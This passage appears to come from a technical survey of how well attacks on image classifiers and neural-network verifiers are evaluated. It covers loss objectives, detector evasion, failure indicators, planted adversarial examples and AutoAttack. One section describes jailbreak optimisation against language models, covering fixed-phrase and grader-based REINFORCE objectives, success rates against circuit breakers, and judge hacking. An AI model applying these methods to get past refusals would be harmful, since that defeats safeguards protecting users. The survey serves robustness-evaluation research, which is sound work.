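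None of the three objectives is best everywhere. In Croce and Hein's nine tests on randomised defences, cross-entropy beat the logits ratio every time. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a gradient taken through the logits is distorted in Bayesian networks, which average their probabilities over many random settings of the parameters. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin the most reliable single objective on average, though it did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between cross-entropy and one of the others during the same run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average. An evaluator who has tried only one objective therefore can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the objective suited it badly.

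### Carlini and Wagner's seven candidates

The margin became popular through a comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Carlini and Wagner were looking for the smallest change that makes a model choose a particular target class $t$. They minimised

$$D(x, x') + c \cdot g(x'),$$

where $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the attack has reached the target, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. They tried seven versions of $g$ on 1,000 attacks, with up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$. These are the results for handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes and one of their three methods of keeping pixels within the valid range.

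| What $g$ measures | Attacks that succeeded | Average ℓ2 change when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Another logarithmic function of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
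| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The second row's average change, the smallest in the table, leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the hard ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, the logit margin needed the smallest change and cross-entropy the largest. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is true only within this group, since three others failed about half the time.

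Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to how steep each function is. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays flat at first and then climbs steeply. The average gradient of the cross-entropy version was $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search moves quickly toward the target class without limiting the size of the change. With the logit margin, one value of $c$ can work throughout. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) likewise recommends logit-based objectives, after finding that vanishing losses can weaken the same attack when it uses probabilities or cross-entropy.

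Even with the right objective, $c$ needs tuning. Carlini and Wagner used the smallest value for which the attack succeeded. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of the smallest they found with any $c$, and in 98% it was within 30%. The true minimum may be smaller than the smallest they found.

### One search per wrong class

An attack that maximises the untargeted margin pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but that class may be unable to overtake the true class within the allowed perturbation. Take a linear classifier and an attacker who can change one pixel by an amount $u$ between −1 and 1. Class B's logit minus the true class's is $-0.3 - 0.2u$, and class C's logit minus the true class's is $-0.4 + 0.5u$. At $u = 0$, B is closer to overtaking the true class, so the attack lowers the pixel. It stops at $u = -1$, where B still trails by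 0.1. An attack aimed at C would have raised the pixel to $u = 1$, where C leads by 0.1 and the model misclassifies the input.

Running a separate attack for each wrong class avoids this trap, and it loses nothing, because the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{x'} \max_{i \ne y} \,(z_i - z_y) \;=\; \max_{i \ne y} \max_{x'} \,(z_i - z_y) .$$

Each search on the right-hand side maximises a simpler function. On a linear classifier, each can be solved exactly, so together they give the best possible attack. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this approach MultiTargeted and derive conditions under which it is guaranteed to find an optimal perturbation. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255, the best result on that model's public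 leaderboard at the time. AutoAttack later reached 44.04%.

Targeting every wrong class takes more computation as the number of classes grows, so on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They also had to change the denominator of the logits ratio for targeted attacks, because if the target ranks third, the original ratio is −1 whatever the logits are, and its gradient is zero. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version beat the untargeted one with five restarts in 35 of 36 cases, once by 12.48 points. On handwritten digits the untargeted version usually did better, so targeting doesn't always make an attack stronger when the number of search steps is limited.

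### Defences with several parts

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. A successful attack must then find an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Let $a$ be the classifier's margin, positive when the label is wrong, and $b$ a similar score for the detector, positive when it accepts the input. The obvious objective to maximise is a weighted sum, $a + \lambda b$.

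The sum is not consistent. With λ = 1, an input with $a = 5$ and $b = -1$ scores 4, although the detector rejects it. An input with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.2$ fools both parts and scores only 0.4. A larger λ reverses this ranking, but for any fixed λ a large enough $a$ can again outweigh a rejection. The search can also stall where the gradient of $a$ and the weighted gradient of $b$ cancel, at a point that may fool neither part.

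The smaller of the two scores, $\min(a, b)$, is consistent, because it is positive exactly when both are. Its gradient, however, reflects only one part at a time, so a step that helps against the detector may undo progress against the classifier. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) also works on one part at a time but removes this interference. To improve $a$ without disturbing $b$, the attack subtracts from the gradient of $a$ whatever lies along the gradient of $b$:

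$$\nabla a - \frac{\nabla a \cdot \nabla b}{\lVert \nabla b \rVert^2}\, \nabla b .$$

Suppose the gradients are $\nabla a = (4, 0)$ and $\nabla b = (-1, 1)$. Their sum is $(3, 1)$, and a small step in that direction lowers $b$. The formula gives $(2, 2)$, which is at right angles to $\nabla b$, so a small step that way raises $a$ and leaves $b$ nearly unchanged. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes the rule as attacking the classifier while the label is still correct and the detector while it still flags the input. The attack reduced four detection defences to 0% accuracy, and their detectors caught none of the adversarial examples. However, if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction gives zero and this method also stalls.

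### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences to find out whether adaptive attacks had solved the problem of weak evaluations. Almost no defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, the team broke all thirteen, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. Existing techniques were enough to break the defences, so the team concluded that the evaluators' method was at fault.

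Tramèr and colleagues list the themes that each of the thirteen breaks illustrates. For seven breaks, these themes include choosing an easier objective or making the objective consistent.

"The Odds Are Odd" is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than normal images. Its designers tried an adaptive attack that ran PGD and averaged over the noise, but the success rate stayed low. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. One is high when noise often changes the label, and the other is high when the model is unusually confident. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the label. PGD keeps increasing its loss, so the model ends up abnormally confident. Averaging over noise made the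 label more stable but left the confidence too high, because the attack was still maximising the same loss.

The new attack picked a normal image $x_t$ from another class and tried to reproduce its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2 .$$

An adversarial input with the same logits as a normal image from another class gets the wrong label with normal confidence. The attack can therefore optimise a single term that matches those logits, instead of a sum of two competing terms. The paper that proposed the detector claimed a 71.4% detection rate at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images in one version of the defence and 10% in another. When the attack also averaged its objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

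Another defence, "Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy", replaces the usual training loss. It was one of the few among the thirteen that had not been evaluated with an adaptive attack. Its network turns an image into a list of features $h(x)$ and picks the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. The logits are the negative distances to the centres. Typically the largest was near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy was badly saturated. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, $\lVert h(x') - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$, instead of using cross-entropy, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

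"Error Correcting Codes" combines many networks, each of which predicts one digit of a binary code for the class. It reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have raised suspicion, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. The implementation passed each output through exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. The attackers removed the unnecessary operations and optimised the logit margin, which brought accuracy below 20% at the smaller budget. Running a separate attack targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts each, lowered it to under 5%.

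Tramèr and colleagues' main advice is to keep attacks simple. They start with ordinary gradient descent on a suitable objective for the whole defence and add terms only when this fails, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose. Their attacks were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers that proposed the defences, even when the defence was complicated. One defence based on generative models adds four scores for each class, but they found that only one mattered. To get past its detector on CIFAR-10, they first tried to minimise the detector's own statistic, which was slow and didn't work. They then tried matching the internal features of an image from another class, which worked every time.

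Although a perfect match with the chosen image guarantees success, an attack can succeed without matching any image. Matches are also hard to find on adversarially trained networks, so failing to find one is weak evidence of robustness.

### Objectives for language models

A language model generates a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to comply anyway. The usual surrogate for jailbreaks is the probability that the model starts its reply with a fixed phrase agreeing to the request. Writing $\tilde x$ for the altered prompt and $r_0$ for the phrase, the attack solves

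$$\max_{\tilde x} \; P(r_0 \mid \tilde x).$$

Maximising the probability of a chosen opening gives a usable gradient, but this objective is not consistent. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a prompt that gives the chosen opening a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continues with something harmless. A model may also start with a refusal and then answer the request, which this objective would score as a failure.

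Their alternative scores the meaning of the whole reply. An automatic grader, itself a language model, gives each reply $r$ a harmfulness score $R(r)$ between 0 and 1, and the attack maximises the average score over the replies that the model might give:

$$\max_{\tilde x} \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde x)}\big[R(r)\big].$$

If the grader's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is the probability of a harmful reply, which is what the attacker wants to raise. To estimate its gradient, Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. In its basic form, the attack samples $K$ replies and compares each one's score with the average of the others:

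$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ R(r_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(r_j) \Big]\, \nabla \log P(r_i \mid \tilde x).$$

Suppose the grader gives four replies scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first gets a weight of 1 and the others −1/3 each, so the attack makes the first reply more likely and the others less likely. If all four scores are 0, as is usual early in an attack on a model that refuses, every weight is 0 and the attack has no direction to move in. Geisler and colleagues therefore shift the weights slightly, so that the attack makes refusals less likely even when the sample contains no harmful reply. They also add chosen replies to the sample, including the fixed phrase and the best harmful reply found so far, which biases the estimate but makes it usable.

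They tested the objective on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own grader. They used two existing attacks: GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which replaces one token of the prompt at a time, and a version of PGD adapted to text. The models are small, openly available ones from 2023 and 2024. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | GCG, fixed phrase | GCG, graded replies | PGD, fixed phrase | PGD, graded replies |
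|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

They also attacked Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. GCG's success rate rose from 2% with the fixed phrase to 23% with graded replies. The paper's abstract gives 50%, but that figure can't fairly be compared with the 2%, because it covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies it had obtained there.

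Graded replies make each step take more computation, on average 9.4 times as much for GCG and 33.3 times as much for PGD, which could explain some of the gain. Geisler and colleagues checked this on 50 of the requests by giving ordinary GCG ten times as many steps. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better for most running times. In another test, they had GCG propose random token changes without using the gradient, and used the new objective only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, which suggests that the fixed phrase had limited the attack more than the search method had.

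### Errors of the automatic grader

An objective based on a grader is only as consistent as the grader. If the grader scores some harmless replies as harmful, the attack can succeed by finding those replies, a problem known as judge hacking. Optimisation makes such errors much more common than they would be in a random sample. Suppose a grader scores 1% of harmless replies as harmful. GCG with graded replies generates about two new replies at each of its 500 steps, or roughly 1,000 in all. If the errors were independent, the attack would almost certainly come across at least one wrongly scored reply, and would then make that reply more likely. The opposite error, scoring harmful replies as harmless, steers the attack away from prompts that work.

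In the GCG experiments, the same grader guided the attack and counted its successes, so any grading mistake raised both the attack's score and its success count. The PGD experiments used a different grader to guide the attack. Their gains were still large on the Gemma models, at 26 and 30 points, but only 5 points on Llama 2 and 12 on Llama 3. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples of successful attacks and saw no systematic problem, though they mention that the model with circuit breakers often began to stutter late in its replies.

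*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that automatic graders overstated attack success by as much as 213% compared with human judgements. At that rate, an attack that works on 10% of requests would appear to work on 31%. The paper's own attack optimises a grader's score, so the team counted only replies that scored about 0.8 or higher, checked the results with a second grader and asked people to judge a sample. The attack still outperformed its strongest competitor when people judged the replies. Without such checks, a new objective can raise the reported success rate even if the number of harmful replies stays the same.

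## Tests that reveal a weak attack

An evaluator can show that an attack is suboptimal without knowing the best possible result. Some results are impossible for an optimal attack, so a single such result shows that the attack is weak. An evaluator can also plant an adversarial example in a copy of the model, and so know before running the attack that it should succeed.

### Consistency checks

One of the simplest tests is to compare accuracy under attack with accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker may always leave an input unchanged, so an optimal attack can't raise accuracy. PGD raised accuracy on the third revision of Sabre to 100%, so the attack had to be faulty.

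If an attack succeeds less often with a larger perturbation budget, it is suboptimal at that budget by at least the drop in success rate. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Suppose an attack leaves 40% accuracy at 4/255 and 50% at 8/255. The adversarial examples from the first run are also allowed in the second, so the second run was at least 10 points from the best possible.

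With an unlimited budget, an attack must always succeed, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else. If it fails, Carlini concludes that it was applied incorrectly. A limited budget can also expose a weak attack. The "Error Correcting Codes" defence was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. A model without randomness gives that square a single label, which is right for only one class, so with ten equally common classes robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The attack therefore fell short of optimal by nearly 30 percentage points, if not more, which a reader could have worked out without running any code.

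A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because an attacker who knows the model can also run any black-box attack. When a black-box attack does better, Carlini suggests finding out why the gradient-based attack missed the inputs that only the black-box attack broke. He also suggests a crude random search that tries a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, automates part of this check by flagging an evaluation if AutoAttack's black-box component leaves lower accuracy than its gradient-based ones. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, warn that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, since searching without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

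Adding steps should eventually stop improving an attack's result. If doubling the steps cuts the defence's accuracy from 50% to 30%, even more steps might cut it further. Carlini recommends plotting the success rate against the number of steps and checking that the curve levels off. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, he had always seen it level off within 1,000 steps. Smaller steps or larger allowed changes require more steps. A flat curve is only weak evidence that an attack is near-optimal, because the curve is also flat from the first step if the attack's gradient is zero.

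These checks can show that an attack is weak but not that it is strong. An attack that is 20 points from optimal at every budget passes the budget check, and it passes the black-box check if the black-box attack is even worse. Researchers still rely on these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack in response to the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and proof of convergence. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it is a fixed set of attacks that does not adapt to a particular defence.

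### Indicators of attack failure

A consistency check shows that something is wrong with an attack, but not what. Pintor and colleagues looked for the cause in the attack's gradients, its loss at each step and the points it visited. They defined six indicators, each tied to a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component with BPDA |
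| Unstable predictions | The loss varies a lot between points very close to the input | Average over the randomness or over nearby points, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack came across an adversarial example but returned an input that fails | Return the best point found, not the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more or larger steps |
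| Transfer failure | The result fools the model used in the search but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the search |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose a different objective |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the input and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and averages the relative differences:

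$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

A value of 10% or more triggers the indicator. For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss reached by step $i$ of an attack that minimises its loss. The indicator compares the improvement in the last ten of $n$ steps with the improvement over the whole run:

$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}} .$$

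If the loss fell from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and was 1.2 after 90 steps, then $D$ is 0.2/4, or 5%. This is above the 1% limit, so the attack stopped too early.

Doing the checks in this order saves computation. Before running the attack, the evaluator tests the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten inputs, because a failure in either would make the full run useless. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these explains why the attack failed, the evaluator removes the limit on how much the attack can change an input and runs it again on ten inputs.

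Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, then applied the fixes.

| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
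| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with an added layer that distorts gradients | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
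| Deep neural rejection (adds a class for suspicious inputs) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The original attack on the ensemble defence took only ten steps of 0.003. These move a pixel by at most 0.030, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the edge of its 0.031 budget. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. On k-winners-take-all, PGD found an adversarial example for 23 of the 100 images but then returned an input that the model classified correctly. The repaired attack on this defence still triggered two indicators, so the 9% accuracy measured with it is probably too high.

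No indicator fired on an undefended network, where PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it reduced accuracy to 48%. These two controls show that the indicators don't fire on every model. But Pintor and colleagues chose the defences mostly because other researchers had already shown the original evaluations to be wrong, and they set the thresholds on the same models. The table therefore shows that the indicators can diagnose known faults, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would find an unknown one. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before.

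Pintor and colleagues also ran PGD with automatic step sizes on six newer image classifiers with published robustness claims. The only test that indicated a problem was removing the perturbation budget. Even without a budget, the attack failed on all ten test images for one model and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures are a fair warning, but they don't show how close the attack is to optimal at 8/255, because an attack can be far from optimal with an unlimited budget and still be close to optimal at that smaller one.

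The silent success indicator revealed that PGD returned the last point instead of the best one in all four of the most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). Anyone who had tested a defence with these versions may have overstated its robustness. Errors in attack code have persisted since then. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result from a large pool. On CIFAR-10, PGD with automatic step sizes scored 90.9% when they ran it from the library AdvLib and 26% when they ran it from ART. They attribute the difference to details such as the loss function and the number of restarts. An attack's name is therefore not a guide to its strength unless someone has tested the code.

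### Planting an adversarial example

All the checks so far detect symptoms of failure. Zimmermann and colleagues instead test the attack on a task with a known answer. They build a copy of the defended network that is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds one.

Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into logits. The test treats each image separately and keeps every layer except the last, so whatever made the original defence hard to attack is likely to remain.

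1. Draw 999 random altered versions of the image that stay a little inside the budget, and one at a corner of the allowed set, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε.
2. Pass all of them, together with the original image, through the defence's own layers and collect the features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the corner image one label and all the others another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
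4. Shift the boundary between the two labels until it almost touches the corner image, which leaves the attack little room. Rescale the logits to match the original model's range, so that an attack that fails on very large logits also fails here.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier. It succeeds if it finds any allowed input with the second label, whether or not it is the planted one.
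6. Give a random search a comparable number of tries.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Every modified model is built to be breakable, so any failure is a miss by the attack. The score includes all of these misses, unlike a count of past successes, and so estimates the attack's power on the modified models.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. In the first, the planted image must also get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because a detector designed for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new one. The second version reverses the detector's output, so the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector flags.

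Zimmermann and colleagues tested the attacks from thirteen published defence papers on 512 CIFAR-10 images, and eleven failed. Two of the eleven targeted defences that nobody had yet broken. The attack in "Get Fooled for the Right Reason" found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because its code left part of the network free to change during the attack. After the team fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and reduced accuracy on the real defence from 60.15% to 1% or less. The attack on the detector ML-LOO was not designed to evade detection, and it scored 26% on one version of the test and 63% on the other. A new attack that also imitated the features of a normal image scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. In both cases the test flagged the attack as weak before the defence was broken, which is stronger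 evidence for the method than flagging weak attacks on defences already known to be broken.

### What passing shows

The two flawed evaluations that passed had different faults. The attack on EMPIR, an ensemble defence, pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of from the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted-example test can't reveal this mistake, because its two-label classifier is always right about the original image. Evaluators can detect it by checking that no image the model gets wrong before the attack counts as right afterwards. For the other defence, which used feature scattering, the modified classifier was too easy to fool. Random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, even after the team raised the number of ordinary points from 999 to 9,999.

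The test's difficulty depends on choices like this one. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse. Without that check, a pass is uninformative, because nearly any attack passes a version that is easy enough. They tried the test on one defence with three attacks of known relative strength, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted image, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. A well-tuned test can therefore distinguish an attack that is nearly good enough from a better one.

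The paper's abstract reports that stronger attacks pass the test, but four of the thirteen failed it, even though each had broken its defence. The adversarial examples an attack finds are real whatever it scores. A low score means only that when the attack finds no adversarial example, this is weak evidence that none exists. These four defences may therefore be even weaker than the stronger attacks made them look.

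Two of thirteen flawed evaluations (15%) passed, compared with nine of thirteen stronger attacks (69%), so a pass was 4.5 times as common among the stronger attacks. An evaluator who had thought an attack had a 50% chance of being sound could raise that estimate to about 82% after a pass. The sample is small, and "stronger" only means better than the original attack, so a pass is a rough guide to soundness and no evidence that an attack is near-optimal.

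A natural adversarial example may also be harder to find than a planted one. The test has only two classes, so cross-entropy ranks inputs correctly and the attack has only one wrong class to target. An attack can therefore pass the test but fail on the real model if its objective is misleading only with three or more classes. The new last layer is also linear and freshly trained, so the test provides little information about a defence whose original last layer obstructs the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, and expect designers of unusual defences to write their own tests.

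### Counterexamples trained to stay hidden

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on models with deliberately hidden adversarial examples. A verifier with a bug may "prove" something false, and nobody notices if no attack can find the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed models with counterexamples that they knew about but attacks would miss. They point out that Zimmermann and colleagues had not designed their planted examples to escape strong attacks.

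They trained 26 small networks on random data with two classes and 10 to 75 numbers per input. For each of ten inputs per network, they picked a random counterexample near the edge of the budget. The training loss had two conflicting parts. One made the network misclassify the chosen counterexamples, and the other was adversarial training, which made it correctly classify everything PGD could find nearby.

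Two details of the training made the counterexamples hard to find. First, the training stopped rewarding the wrong class once its logit led by 0.01, because a confident mistake tended to make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. In a comparison on four settings, 58% to 100% of the counterexamples stayed hidden with this limit, and at most 12% did without it. Second, the training used the perturbations that PGD had found over up to 300 recent rounds. When it used only those from the latest round, no counterexamples stayed hidden.

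Zhou and colleagues then attacked every model with AutoAttack and with PGD from 1,000 starting points at 5,000 steps each, or five million gradient steps per input. Neither attack found 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The best possible attack succeeds on all 206 of these inputs, so the optimality gap on them is 100 percentage points. The networks have none of the usual causes of gradient masking, such as rounding or random choices. Both attacks missed these counterexamples despite the usual remedies for a weak evaluation, which are more restarts, more steps and a second type of attack.

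The regions of inputs that fool a model can be extremely thin. On one model with a budget of 0.5 and 25 input values, the counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube extending that distance in each direction fills about one part in $10^{82}$ of the allowed set. The real regions may be larger, since they can stretch further in some directions, but random search has no realistic chance of hitting them. Gradients also give an attack little guidance, because the model is only slightly wrong in these regions.

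Zhou and colleagues kept only the counterexamples that both PGD and AutoAttack had missed, so the zero success rate doesn't estimate how often either attack fails in practice. The models are tiny, and it took special training to produce regions of adversarial examples that these attacks miss. It is unknown whether ordinary training also produces such regions, and running attacks can't settle the question, because if every attack missed a region, the results would be the same as if it didn't exist. The benchmark does show that an attack can pass every check in this section and still miss adversarial examples on an ordinary-looking network.

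It also exposed errors in three well-known verifiers, which claimed to have proved some of these inputs safe. Two of them shared a library that made a wrong assumption about one type of layer, and the library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Verifiers used to judge an attack therefore need testing too.

The yearly competition for verifiers has recently used tests of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set of problems based on SoundnessBench. Every problem had a counterexample, so any claim of safety pointed to a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version with a second type of network, and a change in how the organisers check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly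 outside the limits, so one program could prove a model safe while another presented a counterexample, and both could count as right. The organisers now allow no tolerance on the input. If rounding alone might explain the wrong output, they accept the answer but don't use it as evidence that another program made an error. Anyone who plants an example this close to a decision boundary faces the same problem and has to confirm that it fools the model on the software in use.

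Another set in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, also contains problems with no solution. Its designer generated 100 logical formulas, half of which can be made true by some assignment of true and false to their variables, and turned each into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true. If an attack reports success on any of the other 50, its counterexample must be invalid, a fault that planted examples alone can't reveal. Deciding whether such a formula can be made true is NP-complete, so no attack can be both fast and always successful on all networks of this kind, whatever their size, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

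## What beating other attacks shows

A paper that proposes a new attack usually reports that it beats its baselines, the existing attacks that its designers compare it with. It is tempting to conclude that the new attack is near-optimal. The argument runs as follows:

1. The new attack leaves lower accuracy than every baseline.
2. The best baseline was already near-optimal.
3. So the new attack is near-optimal.

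The comparison supports only the first premise. Suppose the best baseline leaves a model with 50% accuracy and the new attack leaves 45%. For the same model and budget,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{baseline}} - 5 \text{ points}.$$

The baseline was therefore at least 5 points from optimal, but the new attack could be anywhere from 0 to 45 points from it. A larger margin wouldn't be better evidence that the new attack is near-optimal, because it counts against the second premise. If the new attack had left 20%, the baselines would have been at least 30 points from optimal, and a reader would have more reason to suspect that a third attack could go lower. A small margin is ambiguous too, since both attacks may be near the optimum or the same obstacle may have stopped both from reaching it.

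### How comparisons mislead

Even concluding that the new attack is better than the old ones requires a fair comparison. Cinà and colleagues found that papers typically compare a new attack with its predecessors using different models, settings and amounts of computation.

An untuned baseline is easy to beat. When Croce and Hein introduced PGD with automatic step sizes, they ran ordinary PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and compared their attack with whichever version did best on each model. Their attack won on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the logits-ratio loss. It lost mainly on models where the largest step size worked best, which they attribute to gradient masking. A comparison with one default step size could have missed these cases.

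Two attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Some attacks restart several times or search for good settings as they run. Some versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

A faulty baseline can also make a new attack look like an advance. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ART's version of PGD with automatic step sizes did badly because it started from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance before trying small perturbations. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used the logits ratio, scored 95.9%.

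Finally, an attack that beats others on one model may not beat them on another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers often test new attacks on just two well-known public models, one of them Mądry and colleagues'. On the CIFAR-10 version of that model, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three of the 10,000 test images. Designers could gain that much by trying settings until one happened to suit the model.

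### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer to badly tuned evaluations. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes, maximising cross-entropy.
2. The same method with the logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. It approximates the boundary between the true class and each of nine wrong classes by a flat surface.
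4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps. The automatic rule starts with a large step size, 2ε, to explore the allowed set, then reduces it to refine the result. At preset points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if neither the step size nor the best objective value has changed since the last check. The search then resumes from the best point found so far.

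AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Athalye and colleagues had recommended this in 2018. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still correct on $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i).$$

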